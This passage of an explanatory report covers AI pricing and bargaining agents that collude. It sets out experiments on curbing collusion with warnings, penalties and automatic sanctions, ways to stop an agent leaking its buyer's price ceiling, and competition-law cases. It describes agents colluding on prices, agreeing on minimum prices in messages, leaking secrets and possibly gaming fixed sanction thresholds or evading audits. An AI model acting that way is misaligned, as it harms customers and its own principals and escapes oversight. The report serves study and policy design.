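| Measure | Price, profit wording | Runs above competitive price | Price, undercutting wording | Runs above competitive price |
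|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty for overcharging | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 2 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows and about 1.38 in the last. The warning lowered prices where they were high. Prices that had been low were slightly higher with the warning, but seven runs are too few to tell whether that increase is real. Garra calls the results exploratory.

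The penalty works like damages in a lawsuit. A simulated regulator adds up how much each seller has overcharged so far, multiplies the total by a probability of detection that rises with the market price, and deducts the result from the seller's profit. The agents see only the lower profit. Garra took the idea from the economist Joseph Harrington, who found that damages lower the price an established cartel settles on, but a fixed fine doesn't change it. A fixed fine gives the cartel no reason to choose a price of 1.50 over 1.90, because it expects to pay the same fine at either price.

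This regulator knows the competitive price and collects the penalty immediately. A real court would have to estimate that price, and the firm might pay years later, after replacing the agent. A firm could imitate the penalty by subtracting expected damages from the profit it reports to its agent, but it would do so only if it expected to pay them.

The third seller drew its prices at random around 1.47 and competed for the same customers. It had the largest effect, but a platform that copied the idea would need a real seller with goods to supply. Garra also points out that prices below the competitive level may reflect excessive pressure.

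### Keeping secrets from one's own agent

A buyer's surest way to keep its agent from leaking a price ceiling is not to tell the agent what it is. The agent can collect offers and pass them to a separate program that returns only yes or no. A supplier's agent could still find the ceiling by halving the range of possible values with each offer. It would need about ten answers to pick out one value in 1,000, so the buyer must also limit the number of offers. However, an agent that doesn't know the ceiling may bargain less well.

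Reid and colleagues suggest that agents use cryptographic certificates, which can prove that a buyer has enough money without revealing its balance. They also recommend that a person approve irreversible or high-value transactions. But a person who has to approve hundreds of deals a day may stop reading them. Wiping an agent's memory between tasks can break a habit of colluding, but the agent loses what it has learned about the firm's suppliers.

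### Rules that a platform can enforce

Reid and colleagues argue that a platform's shared rules must require every participant to adopt controls against collusion. A platform also decides what bidders learn about each other. It could hide rivals' past prices, and Idowu and colleagues suggest that it could also delay or aggregate its results, show each agent a different part of the market, or keep changing the names under which agents appear.

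Delaying the publication of results lets a cheat profit for longer before anyone responds. The two sellers' pact in the earlier example needed a discount factor δ of at least 0.5. If a price cut takes k rounds to discover, the pact needs δ^k to be at least 0.5. A firm that values next year's profit at 40% of this year's could therefore sustain a pact in weekly auctions unless the delay exceeded about 39 weeks. The two hauliers wouldn't need published results, because the one whose turn it was to win would know at once that the other had undercut it.

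Changing agents' names makes it harder for them to form lasting partnerships, but also makes their misconduct harder to track over time. A platform could show bidders temporary names and keep permanent ones in its own records.

*Institutional AI* tested published rules with automatic sanctions. In its experiment, two firms each choose how much of two products to make, and the price of each product falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are the reverse. The experiment replicates an earlier study in which the price was 100 minus half the combined output. With those figures, if the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is 63.3, and each earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none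 of the other, the price rises to 70, and each earns 1,800.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six pairings. They ran 90 markets with no rules, 90 with the written prohibition and 90 with sanctions. In the markets with sanctions, a program checked the firms' output for signs such as specialisation, concentration and simultaneous changes. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspend it. Each agent saw its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

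| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The score fell with sanctions in all six pairings. Publishing the rules alone wasn't enough. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. The theory is that collusion stops being profitable when the chance of a sanction times its size is at least the gain. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round and the lowest fine is 630, so the fine would have to apply in at least 57% of colluding rounds.

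The results are less impressive than they look, because the score measures concentration and specialisation, the same things the program punishes and tells agents to avoid. The score doesn't include the price. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would still be 70 and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition, but the score would be 0. The program also checks for suspiciously similar output, so it might catch this arrangement, though small variations could hide it. The fall in profits doesn't show that customers paid less, since fines account for part of it. The agents with sanctions also received advice every round, while those with the prohibition did not, so the fines may not explain all of the improvement.

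Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping secret the triggers for automatic limits on the use of shared resources. A platform could publish the offences and penalties but not the exact thresholds.

### Borrowing from the fight against human cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures used against human cartels into five groups and propose a version of each for agents.

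| Measure against human cartels | Version for agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, such as fines and bans | Reduce an agent's score, remove its tools or exclude it | A developer can relaunch a slightly altered copy |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Spare the first agent that reports the others, or pay it a bounty | Agents may make false reports, or have no notion that they are colluding |
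| Monitoring and audits | Log messages, actions and memory, and audit at random | Agents may learn to evade checks, and similar training can look like coordination |
| Market design, such as sealed bids | Limit communication and bring in new or different agents | The limits can also hinder useful cooperation and reporting |
| Governance, such as staff rotation | Rotate models, partners and overseers | People can't review millions of interactions a day |

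Rotation and variety have some experimental support, from Cahyono's code-checking agents and from some of the pricing markets, but neither worked reliably.

Leniency works on human cartels because each member fears that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, in which MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members paid €2.93 billion between them. Firms whose agents have colluded could likewise compete to hand over their logs first. But leniency offers immunity from punishment, so it gives a firm no reason to confess if its conduct was lawful, as tacit collusion usually is.

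Idowu and colleagues also describe a rule by Banerjee (2023) that needs no confession. A platform promises to top up the income of the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. Suppose colluding earns an agent 10 a round, while undercutting earns it 15 in the first round and 5 in every later one. If the platform raises the 5 to 10, undercutting earns more than colluding, however patient the agent is. Since every agent would gain by undercutting, the pact should never form and the platform should never have to pay. The promise might also work on language models that keep prices high to avoid a price war. But agents could take turns colluding and defecting to collect the payments.

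### Who should answer for an agent?

A penalty affects an agent only if the agent is pursuing what the penalty takes away and will still be there to respond. The agents in Garra's markets and in the output game met both conditions, because they were told to maximise profit and had a record of earlier rounds. An agent that starts fresh with each tender has no future income to protect. Its developer can retrain it after an offence, which may improve later copies, but the prospect of retraining won't deter an agent that doesn't care about it.

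The firm behind the agent does have lasting interests. It owns assets, chooses the model and the instructions, and keeps the extra profit when its agent colludes. Idowu and colleagues object that it may be arbitrary to punish a firm for behaviour that emerged without anyone programming it. This is a good argument against prison sentences or punitive fines where nobody was at fault, but a weaker one against making the firm repay what it overcharged customers, because it didn't earn that money by competing.

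Making firms repay only what they overcharged does little to deter collusion if most of it goes undetected. If a firm expects to pay in only one case out of three, it must pay three times the overcharge for collusion to stop being profitable. American law already lets private plaintiffs claim triple damages for antitrust violations. Liability could also discourage firms from keeping records of their agents' reasoning, since the records could be used as evidence against them, so a regulator would have to require firms to keep them. If one company runs the agents of two competitors, it may be the only party able to see them coordinating, which is a reason to give it some of the responsibility.

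### What competition law forbids

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel behaviour doesn't by itself prove an agreement, and in 1993 it said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. The classic reason, given by the legal scholar Donald Turner in 1962, is that a court can't sensibly order a firm to set prices as though it didn't know how its rivals would respond. His argument is weaker for software, because a court could order a firm to stop showing its agent rivals' prices. Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain pricing programs, which investigators could identify by testing.

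If agents agree on a minimum price in messages, as the vending agents did, that is an agreement in the ordinary sense. It is an open question whether the law treats it as the firms' agreement when no person at either firm knew about it.

The best-known American case concerned RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes a settlement that stops the software from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents. According to ProPublica, RealPage must also remove or redesign features that restrict rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

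Renters brought their own case against RealPage and dozens of landlords, and in October 2026 a judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). According to a notice from the renters' lawyers (Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld, 2026), the defendants denied wrongdoing and the court had not decided who was right. The settlements therefore leave the main legal questions unanswered. A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) also says the case is not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing.

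The RealPage case was about shared private data, so it offers little help against agents that only watch public prices. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiment with unequal data supports the theory behind the case, but a shop's past prices are usually public. Under a related judgment published by the U.S. Department of Justice, information doesn't become non-public merely because a third party charges a subscription for it. Using the same software isn't enough to break the law either. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who argued that competing hotels had restrained trade by each licensing the same pricing software.

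California has gone further with Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026. The law covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids anyone to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce another party into adopting the price it recommends. Plaintiffs can also bring a case more easily, because they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two firms that rent the same language model and instruct it separately could still argue that they neither agreed on anything nor coerced anyone.

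European Union law forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The ban covers firms that knowingly cooperate without a formal deal, but still lets each firm adapt to what its rivals do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control, so a firm can't escape liability by blaming the software. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a travel booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. A firm whose agent receives a rival's proposal and stays silent might face a similar presumption, if courts treat the firm as knowing what its agent has read.

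The United Kingdom has a similar prohibition. In 2016 its competition authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, for agreeing with a competitor, GB eye, that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. The two used repricing software to carry out the agreement, and GB eye escaped a fine by reporting it. British authorities can also order changes to a market without proving that anyone broke the law. In 2014, after finding that cement producers were coordinating, they ordered one of them to sell a plant and restricted the publication of sales data. This power comes closest to a legal remedy for pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement.

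### When the agent betrays its own principal

Competition law protects customers and offers little to a firm whose own AI agent has leaked its price ceiling. A purchasing manager who leaked it would breach a duty of loyalty, and the firm could sue. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent, so the program owes no duty of loyalty. It also has no money to pay damages.

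The firm therefore has to rely mainly on its contracts. It can ask the agent's supplier to guarantee security and keep logs, though standard software terms often limit what a supplier has to pay. It can also agree with its trading partners on rules for their agents. Reid and colleagues suggest naming an arbitrator to settle disputes and allowing a period in which either side can cancel a high-value deal.

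Without such terms, a bad deal may stand. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a customer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court ruled that it had no right to. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. A buyer whose agent had revealed its price ceiling would have similar trouble proving that the supplier knowingly took advantage, because the supplier's agent might have devised the trick without any person knowing.
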